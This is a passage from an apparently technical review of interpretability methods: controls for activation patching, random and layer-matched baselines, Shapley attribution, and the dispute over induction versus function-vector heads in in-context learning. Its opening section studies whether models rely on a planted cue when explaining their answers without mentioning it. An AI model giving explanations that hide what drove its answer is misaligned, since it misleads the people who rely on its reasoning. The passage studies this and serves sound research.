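A model could still use the cue in writing an explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the activations. The prompt always stated that the model had chosen the cued option, and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The outcome was the model's probabilities for the next token. Each effect is expressed as a fraction of the natural cue swap, the shift in those probabilities when the cue in the prompt names a different wrong option.

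In earlier work with a different cue, attribution identified 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the best 24 did 2.42 times as well as random ones, but the ratio fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the required 2.

The next test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the probabilities by 0.194 of the natural swap when both runs had the same cue and by 0.189 when the first run had a different one. The average of the two is the generic part of the effect, and half their difference is the part that depends on the cue:

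generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025.

Almost all of the effect was generic. It came from a misalignment that placed activations for the cue's words on the words of the question. After a correction using a neutral sentence of the same length, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This rules out a large cue-specific effect, but an effect of a few percent is still possible.

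In another check, the cue recommended an option that did not exist. The generic effect was −0.053, about ten times that of the neutral sentence, and again it did not depend on which cue the activations came from.

### The scrambled-label direction

The main test used a direction that carries the identity of the cued option. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activation at the last token of the question as

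activation = question effect + option effect + error.

Subtracting a question's activation under one cue from its activation under another cancels the question effect. A least-squares fit then estimates the effect of each option, and the direction for a pair of options is the difference between their estimates, scaled to length one. On questions not used in the fit, these estimates predicted the differences between cues with an R² of 0.94 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.97 in Qwen3-8B and 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B, where 1 is perfect.

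One intervention erased the part of the activation along this direction. Another replaced that part with the value it takes when the cue names the other option. Each had two control directions, one drawn at random to match the covariance of the activations and one fitted after scrambling the option labels separately for each question.

To pass, the cue direction had to have an effect clearly different from zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% interval. The control's effect also had to be no larger than 10% of the natural swap's effect, in either direction. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before looking at the test questions. The table gives the effects as percentages of the natural swap's effect.

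| Model | Erasing | Replacing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.01% | Replacing had a clear but negligible effect, and failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | 0.00% | Scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect of erasing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | 0.05% | Replacing passed, but with unequal edits |

For Llama-3.2-3B, a researcher who used only random directions as controls could have concluded that the effect was specific to the cue. The covariance-matched random directions had slightly negative effects, and the cue direction's effect was clearly larger in all three repetitions. But directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect, with edits of similar size (0.83 to 1.04 times as large). The cue direction exceeded the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions, by only about 0.1%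 of the natural swap.

The scrambled direction may be a stricter control than it seems, because it still points partly along the ways in which cues differ. It is fitted as a weighted sum of activation differences, each between two real cues, and scrambling changes the labels but not these differences.

The sizes of the replacement edits support this. A replacement edit is large when changing the cue moves the activation a long way along the chosen direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, edits along the scrambled directions were roughly 37% as large as those along the cue direction, compared with 8% for the covariance-matched directions. The scrambled directions may therefore have reproduced some of the effect because they carry information about the cue. The result is good evidence that the effect is not specific to the tested pair of options, but weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue.

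Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling has a different flaw, since it changes which options the fit compares with one another. The control is therefore a stress test and does not isolate the cue's identity.

### The model that passed

Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models and kept the same rules. The cue changed this model's answers by only 29.7 points, less than half the figure for the 3B version, yet the direction's R² was almost the same, at 0.94. R², which measures how accurately one can recover the cue, was therefore a poor indicator of how strongly the cue influenced the answer.

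Erasing the cue direction in this model had an effect of 0.18% on a preliminary set of questions, with an interval that excluded zero, but on the test questions the effect was −0.06%, and the interval included zero. Replacing the direction, however, passed against both controls in all three repetitions.

The edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along random ones, which could explain why the cue direction had a larger effect. If effects grew in proportion to edit size, the scrambled directions would have reproduced about 37% of the cue direction's effect. They reproduced 16% to 23%, so under this assumption size explains only part of the gap. But the effect may not be proportional to size, and only an experiment with edits of equal size could show how much of the gap is due to size.

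A second confound affects all four models. The prompt keeps the answer fixed at the original option, so changing the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer. The model may respond to the disagreement rather than to the option the expert names.

### What a failed control shows

According to Eftekharizadeh, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established". The explanation may still use the cue through another direction, a nonlinear code or components that were not tested.

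The design also made a large effect unlikely. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was layer 2 or 3, close to the original words. The intervention changed one direction at one position, while later layers still had access to the cue sentence in the prompt. The models' written explanations hardly changed either. In one repetition with Llama-3.2-3B, 1,987 of 2,010 interventions, including the controls, had no measurable effect on the text.

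### Comparing with many random sets

Researchers commonly use random components as a control for attention heads, but a single random set can be very misleading. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. Researchers typically find such heads by ranking heads according to their attention to that region.

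Kadir and Sonntag used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. They varied the type of question, the image collection and the tokens whose attention they measured, and obtained 12 sets of 100 heads. For each set, they drew random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

To test steering, they showed the model a grid of four photos and forced the selected heads to attend to one of them. The score was

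P(right answer when the heads attend to the right photo) − P(right answer when they attend to a wrong photo).

This subtraction cancels any effect that does not depend on which photo the heads attend to. None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its random sets. One set scored 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual layer-matched random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have made the same heads look excellent or useless. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set.

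The number of random sets also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the tested set, then

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1).

The smallest possible p-value, reached when the tested set beats every random set, is 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20 and 0.004 with 250. Correcting for 12 tests multiplies this minimum by 12, which gives 0.57 with 20 random sets and 0.048 with 250.

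Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the heads were necessary by preventing them from attending to the image. They measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall when the image was unrelated to the question. Two sets of heads scored 0.116 and 0.126, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 random sets. Both came from prompts such as "Find the truck", with attention measured from the words of the question.

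To rule out general damage, the researchers blocked whole layers, random sets of up to 400 heads, and other groups. None of these scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so attention to the image does not explain the result either.

The steering result may depend on how strong the intervention was. The researchers used a setting from earlier work that adds 10,000 to the attention scores for the chosen region before the model converts them to weights. This forces nearly all of a head's attention onto that region. In a pilot with weaker steering, several of the discovered sets did appear to differ from random ones.

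### Patching through a dormant pathway

A control for the variable's identity does not rule out every misleading effect. *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which patching one direction in an activation changes the output through a normally dormant pathway. Eftekharizadeh counts this paper among the work closest to the cue study.

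Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, but later layers add it to the score for "Mary". The model gets its answer from another component.

An experimenter patches only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt. The "Mary" activation is (1, 0) and the "John" activation is (−1, 0). The patch adds (1, 1) to the "John" activation, which becomes (0, 1), and the score for "Mary" rises by 1.

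The effect depends on the answer as the experimenter hopes. Patching from another "John" prompt changes nothing, and patching from "John" into "Mary" lowers the score by 1. But copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and leaves the score the same.

One can object to calling this an illusion. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same activation consists of two parts that each carry the answer and are read by later layers. Their effects are opposite and normally cancel, so patching one part reveals an influence that the other was offsetting. The negative heads in GPT-2 small oppose the name movers in a similar way.

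Both descriptions fit the network equally well, so we cannot use patching to choose between them. But under both descriptions, the activation as a whole does not pass the answer to later layers during a normal run. Someone who claims that it does should therefore patch the whole activation as well as the chosen direction.

### Information rankings and ablation rankings

Several studies choose components or words by an information measure and then intervene on them. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) checked how well the two steps agree. Five models read a record containing a website's domain name and IP address and had to copy one of the two. The researchers scored each dimension of the selected heads' outputs by how many bits of information it gave about whether a prompt came from this task or was an arithmetic question without a record.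 They also measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell when they set the dimension to zero.

The same dimension comes first in both rankings in only one of the five models. The information score can be high for any dimension that responds to the presence of a record, even if the model doesn't use that dimension to find the answer.

When selecting heads, Kadir and colleagues controlled for this by subtracting the average damage to three other tasks from the damage to retrieval, much as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for their net score. Two of the other tasks kept the record in the prompt but asked something else about it, such as what "IP" stands for. They kept a head only if the difference was above zero, which is a lenient threshold, and they ran the experiment only once per model. But the comparison does address the worry that a head simply responds to the record.

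### Suppressing "Wait"

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* first measured the dependence (HSIC) between a model's last-layer activations and the correct answer at each reasoning step. A step counted as a peak if its score was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Peaks made up 0.5% to 5% of the steps, depending on the model. The most common words at peaks included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", but also ordinary words such as "The" and "Let".

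The researchers then set the probability of generating these words to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, but suppressing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect.

The control matches the number of tokens, but the paper doesn't describe matching them by frequency. Suppose a model would write "So" once in every 50 tokens and a typical random token once in every 100,000. In a 500-token solution, suppressing "So" would interfere about ten times. Suppressing the random token would almost never interfere, so the control would be harmless for that reason alone.

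A better control would suppress words that are equally common but don't occur at peaks. A stronger test would suppress the same word only at peaks in some runs and only at other steps in other runs. If "Wait" matters because of the information in the activation behind it, suppressing it at peaks should do more harm than suppressing it elsewhere.

The intervention also failed to remove what it targeted. When the researchers blocked "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy occasionally rose as they suppressed more words. They interpret these fluctuations as further evidence that the words matter. The substitution is better evidence that the model can reconsider its reasoning without that particular token. For the same reason, a study that blocked "Wait" without lowering accuracy would not show that the model does not need to reconsider.

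The paper also describes two ways of improving accuracy. One sends the activation through a layer twice whenever the model writes one of these words, and the other uses the words to prompt further reasoning. The paper compares both with the unmodified model, but not with the same treatment at other words. The first method responds to the word rather than to a measured peak, because measuring a peak requires the correct answer, which is unknown when the model is in use. The gain could therefore come from extra computation at any frequent word.

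The experiments suggest that a model performs worse when it cannot use certain common words, but they do not show that the information at the peaks is the reason.

### Ablating synergistic heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues ranked attention heads using a form of information decomposition. They had models write 100-token responses and reduced each head's output at every token to its length (the L2 norm). For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two current lengths gave about the next two. They scored each pair on the synergy and the redundancy that persisted from one token to the next.

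Heads whose interactions were mainly synergistic were concentrated in the middle layers, while redundant ones were more common in early and late layers. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

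The random sets matched the number of heads, but the paper does not describe matching them by layer. Suppose a model has 240 heads, 80 of them in the middle layers. Removing a middle head does 2 units of damage and removing any other head does 0.5, regardless of synergy. If the 60 most synergistic heads are all in the middle layers, removing them does 120 units of damage. A random set of 60 would have about 20 middle heads and 40 others, so removing it would do about 60. Synergy would appear to double the damage even though it had no effect. Removing a random set matched by layer would also do 120 units of damage.

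In real models the bias could go either way. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite research in which the middle layers were the easiest to remove. If that holds for the models they tested, matching by layer would make the effect of synergy look larger.

Their training experiment also included a random control but no layer-matched one. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and reinforcement learning improved mathematics accuracy most when they chose the more synergistic half. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference.

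Reducing an output to its length also discards most of what a head can convey. If a name mover writes (3, 4) for "Mary" and (4, 3) for "John", the length is 5 both times, so it carries no information even though the output identifies the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification that cannot capture the full content of a head's output. The length also describes the output before the model applies the weights that write it into the residual stream, so a long output may add little to the stream.

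The decomposition's target is the future length of the same two outputs. It uses neither the correct answer nor the model's choice, so a high rank is not direct evidence about a task. All the evidence that synergistic heads affect behaviour therefore comes from the interventions.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same length-based measure and found a similar pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, removing synergistic heads lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it moderately, and removing redundant heads had the least effect. This makes the ordering less likely to be specific to one set of experiments, but the measure still leaves out the direction of each head's output.

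Zhang and colleagues also found that middle layers represent abstract patterns that carry over to new words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule, and the model's activations for the two were most alike in the middle layers. If those layers do more of the abstract processing, their heads could matter for reasoning whether or not they are synergistic. Removing equal numbers of high-synergy and low-synergy heads from the same layer, with edits of similar size, would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer.

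## Deciding whether the mechanism is the primary one

A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour, sufficient to produce it and specific to the task, and still be a minor cause. Calling it primary means comparing it with rival mechanisms, which requires taking the same measurements on the rivals and deciding what the comparison means.

### Three readings of "primary"

Suppose a model relies on two mechanisms, P and Q, and a researcher measures its accuracy with each combination left working.

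| Mechanisms left working | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| P only | 70% |
| Q only | 60% |
| Both | 90% |

Together the mechanisms add 80 points. The primary one could be the one whose removal loses the most points (the highest necessity score) or the one that recovers the most points alone (the highest sufficiency score). It could also be the one with the highest Shapley value, which is a mechanism's average contribution over all the orders in which the mechanisms could be added. Lloyd Shapley devised this measure in 1953 to divide winnings among a group of players.

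If P comes first, it raises accuracy from 10% to 70%, a gain of 60 points. If it comes second, it raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The average over the two orders is 45 points, or about 56% of the total gain of 80 points.

| Reading | P | Q | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 30 points (37.5%) | 20 points (25%) | 62.5% |
| Recovery alone | 60 points (75%) | 50 points (62.5%) | 137.5% |
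| Shapley value | 45 points (56.25%) | 35 points (43.75%) | 100% |

A paper could therefore correctly report that P accounts for 37.5%, 56% or 75% of the behaviour, depending on the measure. Only the Shapley values add up to 100%. The removal shares add up to less because either mechanism can partly make up for the loss of the other, and the recovery shares add up to more because they count that overlap twice.

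For n mechanisms, the Shapley value of P is

φ(P) = Σ [v(T with P) − v(T)] / [n × C(n − 1, |T|)],

where v is the score with only the listed mechanisms working, T runs over every set of the other mechanisms (including the empty set), |T| is the number of mechanisms in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, use this average because a variable's contribution depends on which others are already accounted for, and any single order would be arbitrary. The cost grows quickly. Twenty mechanisms have more than a million combinations, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

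A Shapley value measures causal contribution only if it is computed from scores that measure causal effects. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes Shapley values for a classifier trained on measurements of attention heads, so each value is a head's share of the classifier's predictive performance. A head could receive a large share even if the language model never used its output.

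### When the readings disagree

With only two mechanisms, the same one always ranks first under all three readings. P leads Q by 10 points in every row of the table above, because each gap equals the difference between the scores for P alone and Q alone. The choice of reading then affects only how large the leading mechanism's share looks.

With three mechanisms, which one ranks first can also change. Suppose accuracy is again 10% when none of them is working. P adds 50 points. S is an exact backup for P, so having both is no better than having one. R adds 30 points whatever else is working.

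| Reading | P | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Recovery alone | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 25 | 30 |

R scores highest by removal and by Shapley value, while P and S tie for highest by recovery. But if the researcher counts P and S as one mechanism with a backup, that mechanism scores 50 on all three measures and ranks above R. Similarly, whether copying by attention heads is the primary cause in GPT-2 small may depend on whether one counts the name movers and backup name movers together, and the Shapley formula does not determine how to group them.

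Steps in a single pathway need similar care. Janzing and colleagues describe a late train A that delays train B, which in turn delays train C. If B had been on time, C would have been too, so B has a large influence. But if B added no delay of its own, its intrinsic contribution is zero. Intrinsic contribution does not carry over directly to a language model with fixed weights, because the prompt determines every activation and the whole contribution would be attributed to it. The example still shows why an earlier component and the later one that passes its signal on are not rivals. A researcher who treats them as rivals may only be comparing two parts of the same circuit.

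### Why interaction leaves no unique division

In the example with P and Q, removing P lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing Q lowers it by 20. Either mechanism alone can supply the remaining 30 of the 80 points. The Shapley value gives each mechanism half of this overlap, so P gets 30 + 15 = 45. The four measured accuracies don't determine that split, and they are also consistent with giving the whole overlap to P or to Q.

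Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it isn't arbitrary, because Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they are not facts about a network, and someone who wants to know what would stop the behaviour doesn't need the shares to add up.

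The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), a paper about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But suppose one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying. Comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would then be a senseless way to work out who contributed more. He argues that when causes interact, we cannot say, even in principle, how much of a single result each one produced.

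Two components can form an AND gate, where the behaviour depends on both. Suppose accuracy is 90% when components P and Q both work and 10% otherwise. Removing either one lowers accuracy by all 80 points, restoring only one recovers nothing, and the Shapley value assigns 40 points to each. This split is equal because the formula is symmetric, so it isn't evidence that P and Q do equal amounts of the computation.

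Lewontin distinguishes this problem from telling apart two alternative causes, such as a single rare gene and the combined effect of ordinary genes and environment. Which alternative is at work can be a good empirical question. Similarly, if only one of P and Q is at work on each prompt, a researcher could count the prompts on which each produces the answer.

The usual way around this difficulty is to divide up variation with an analysis of variance, which measures how much of the difference between individuals goes with differences in their genes and how much with differences in their environments. Lewontin objects that the result describes only one population. An essential gene accounts for no variation where everybody has the same version of it. Similarly, mean ablation gives a score of zero to a component that writes the same value on every prompt, however badly the model would do without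 that value.

Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, a table that lists the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. The table of four accuracies is a small version of this. His complaint that people read shares of variance as predictions about the effects of interventions does not apply to it, because its entries come from interventions. The table also contains more information than any of the shares, since one can calculate all three readings from it but cannot recover it from a single percentage.

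Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly distinguishing effects from the measurable factors behind them. The distinction also applies to circuits. A loss of 30 points is the effect of removing P, but finding out what P computes takes further work.

### A second set of inputs

Even a complete table applies only to the inputs used to produce it. Suppose half the prompts in the example were short and half were long, and the mechanisms did better on different lengths.

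| Mechanisms left working | Short prompts | Long prompts | Half short, half long | A quarter short, three quarters long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| P only | 90% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Q only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last column, P and Q have changed places. Q now accounts for 37.5% by removal, 75% alone and about 56% by Shapley value. The network and its normal accuracy are the same, but Q is now the primary mechanism on all three readings.

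*Diversity and its causes*, a paper on Lewontin's work, asks which distribution of genes and environments should count as standard: a uniform one, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. For a language model, the counterparts might be a balanced set of templates, a benchmark, and the text people actually send it. A claim about what a deployed model mainly relies on would need something close to the last, though none of the three is correct in general.

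### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-documented dispute about which of two mechanisms is primary concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. One of the two mechanisms is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again, the head raises the score of "Dursley". A head in an earlier layer makes this possible by copying information about each token to the position after it.

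Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 models over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their score was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

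token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500,

where the loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual token. (They subtracted in the opposite order. With this sign, a higher score means that the model gains more from context.)

The score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same narrow window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form these heads, showed no such rise. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token, one-layer models improved too. These results make coincidence unlikely, but some broader ability to combine heads may have appeared at the same time and supported other mechanisms as well.

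The ablations are the most direct evidence, but they cover only small models. In small models with only attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the primary mechanism there. This conclusion is well founded partly because nearly everything these models learn from context has to come from attention heads, which leaves few other components that could contain a rival mechanism.

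For models that also have feed-forward blocks, they called the ablation evidence only suggestive. Learning in these models may depend on interactions between heads and blocks, and similar heads may hide one another's importance. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, and they rated the evidence that the heads account for most of the learning there as correlational.

### The rival: function-vector heads

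Another kind of head seems to carry a summary of the task. Given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", a model has to work out that it should give opposites, and copying an earlier word would not help. Todd and colleagues found heads whose average output on such prompts makes the model perform the task when added to a run without useful examples. They called this summary a function vector.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They scored each head for induction by feeding the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measuring how much attention the head paid to the token that came after the current token's earlier appearance. They scored each head for function vectors by shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples, replacing the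 head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the top induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

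Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each ranking, then repeated the test while leaving the other ranking's top 2% intact. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. They used 26 separate tasks to find the function-vector heads.

Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, except in the smallest model, where the effects were similar. The gap widened with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. This suggests that the effect earlier studies credited to induction heads came largely from those that were also function-vector heads.

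This comparison uses removal. If the two sets of heads are disjoint and the rest of the model stays intact, the arithmetic of the P and Q example applies, and function-vector heads would also rank higher by recovery and by Shapley value. Calculating the size of their share would require removing both groups together. At the larger percentages, the sets may also overlap, even with the top 2% excluded from removal.

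How the heads were chosen may also favour function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads by their causal effect on answers to similar tasks, but chose induction heads by how they attend to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents the heads from being fitted to the test questions, but function-vector heads still have the advantage of a selection score that closely resembles the outcome. A stricter comparison would rank both kinds of head by their effect on the same held-out behaviour.

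### How the score changes the verdict

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference on 10,000 texts and found the opposite. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using one name for two behaviours. Olsson and colleagues had already distinguished the two and said they were measuring the loss.

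Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test without ablating the rival mechanism's top heads. They used an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, a "grown" model that started shallow and gained layers by duplication, and a "looped" model that applies some of its layers twice. They also measured how much each ablation raised the loss at each position in the text.

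| Study | Score | Heads whose removal did more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Accuracy with worked examples | Function-vector heads |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Token-loss difference, larger models | Induction heads |
| Kapl and colleagues | Token-overlap F1 with worked examples | Function-vector heads in all three models |
| Kapl and colleagues | Token-loss difference | Induction heads in all three models |
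| Kapl and colleagues | Loss late in the text, with 9% of heads removed | Function-vector heads in the ordinary model, induction heads in the other two |

For the ordinary model, two scores calculated from token losses support different conclusions. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
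| Function-vector heads | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the function-vector heads hurts the model more than removing the induction heads does, at both the early and late positions. But the damage is equal at the two positions, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Although the difference is a reasonable measure of how much a model gains from the context between two points, it is a poor measure of which heads matter most for predicting late tokens.

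Induction heads matter a great deal on tasks built from repetition. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens arranged in recurring chunks. The same token could be followed by different tokens in different chunks. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in "b c a" but by "b" in "c b a". The model therefore had to identify the current chunk to predict the next token.

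Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced accuracy to chance in the two smaller models. In the largest, accuracy fell severely but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect. All results are averages over 32 sequences. They show that these models need induction heads for this behaviour. However, the random heads were a control, not a serious alternative explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether induction heads matter more than function-vector heads.

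A further ablation in the 1.5-billion-parameter model shows why ablation alone would not show whether the mechanism is the primary one. Saanum and colleagues removed a head in the layer before one of the induction heads. The induction head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right chunk. The earlier head supports the induction head's work rather than doing the same work separately.

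*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that removing induction heads had a similarly large effect on recalling a list in order. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability of moving from one item to the next from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. However, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing three induction heads improved performance on some simple repetition tasks.

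### Rivals outside the comparison

A comparison between two kinds of attention head may leave out a stronger candidate. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head from several small models and, separately, the feed-forward block in the same layer. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, removing the head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the block lowered it by 2.16. This result cannot support a claim that attention matters more than feed-forward blocks. It also does not show that the block is the primary mechanism for copying, because a whole block is much larger than one head and may serve many other purposes.

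*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a task in which every sum in the examples is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The heads that carried the "add one" step were not among the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues' method identifies. Comparing only induction heads and function-vector heads could therefore miss an important part of the mechanism on that task.

Attention heads can change function during training, which makes it harder to decide which mechanism is primary. Ablating the finished model cannot resolve this. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which later declined. Few-shot accuracy starts to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising afterwards.

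Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more effective function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be the main reason a model acquired the ability, yet contribute little to it by the end of training. Testing this would mean suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function-vector heads still form. Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with other functions, which would dilute their induction scores. They think this fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

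### What a report should state

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a causal conclusion follows from the data. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that papers in the field should state theirs, as economists do. They ask for the premises that connect the evidence to the claim, whereas Joshi and colleagues ask whether the claim's wording goes beyond the evidence.

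They want each paper to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions. For each one, it should give a test, an analysis of how the results would change if the assumption were false, or a finding that would count against it. The paper should also explain how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

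For activation patching, they list three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate dormant pathways, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. The dispute over in-context learning is mostly about the third assumption. The two sides scored different behaviours, so they could measure their ablation effects perfectly and still disagree about which heads are primary.

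Their evidence that papers omit such statements is limited. None of the ten papers they picked had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not tell whether the main text had one. The criticism of their main example is also too harsh. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, yet Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and devised a completeness test whose hardest version their own circuit failed.

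Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should look for real tests. The risk seems real, since anyone can write "we assume the circuit is complete" without testing it. A table of measurements is harder to fake, and for a claim of primacy it should report the score with each mechanism removed, with each working alone, with both working and with neither, along with the replacement values and the prompts. The paper should also name the rivals it tested, explain how it grouped components into mechanisms, and say which meaning of "primary" it uses.

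Yin and Steinhardt's result might then read as follows. In models with more than a billion parameters, on 19 tasks with ten examples each, mean-ablating function-vector heads lowers accuracy more than mean-ablating the same number of induction heads. Each ablation leaves intact the top 2% of heads of the other kind. Ablating the induction heads has the larger effect on the token-loss difference. The comparison leaves out feed-forward blocks and other kinds of head, and does not measure what share of the behaviour either group accounts for.
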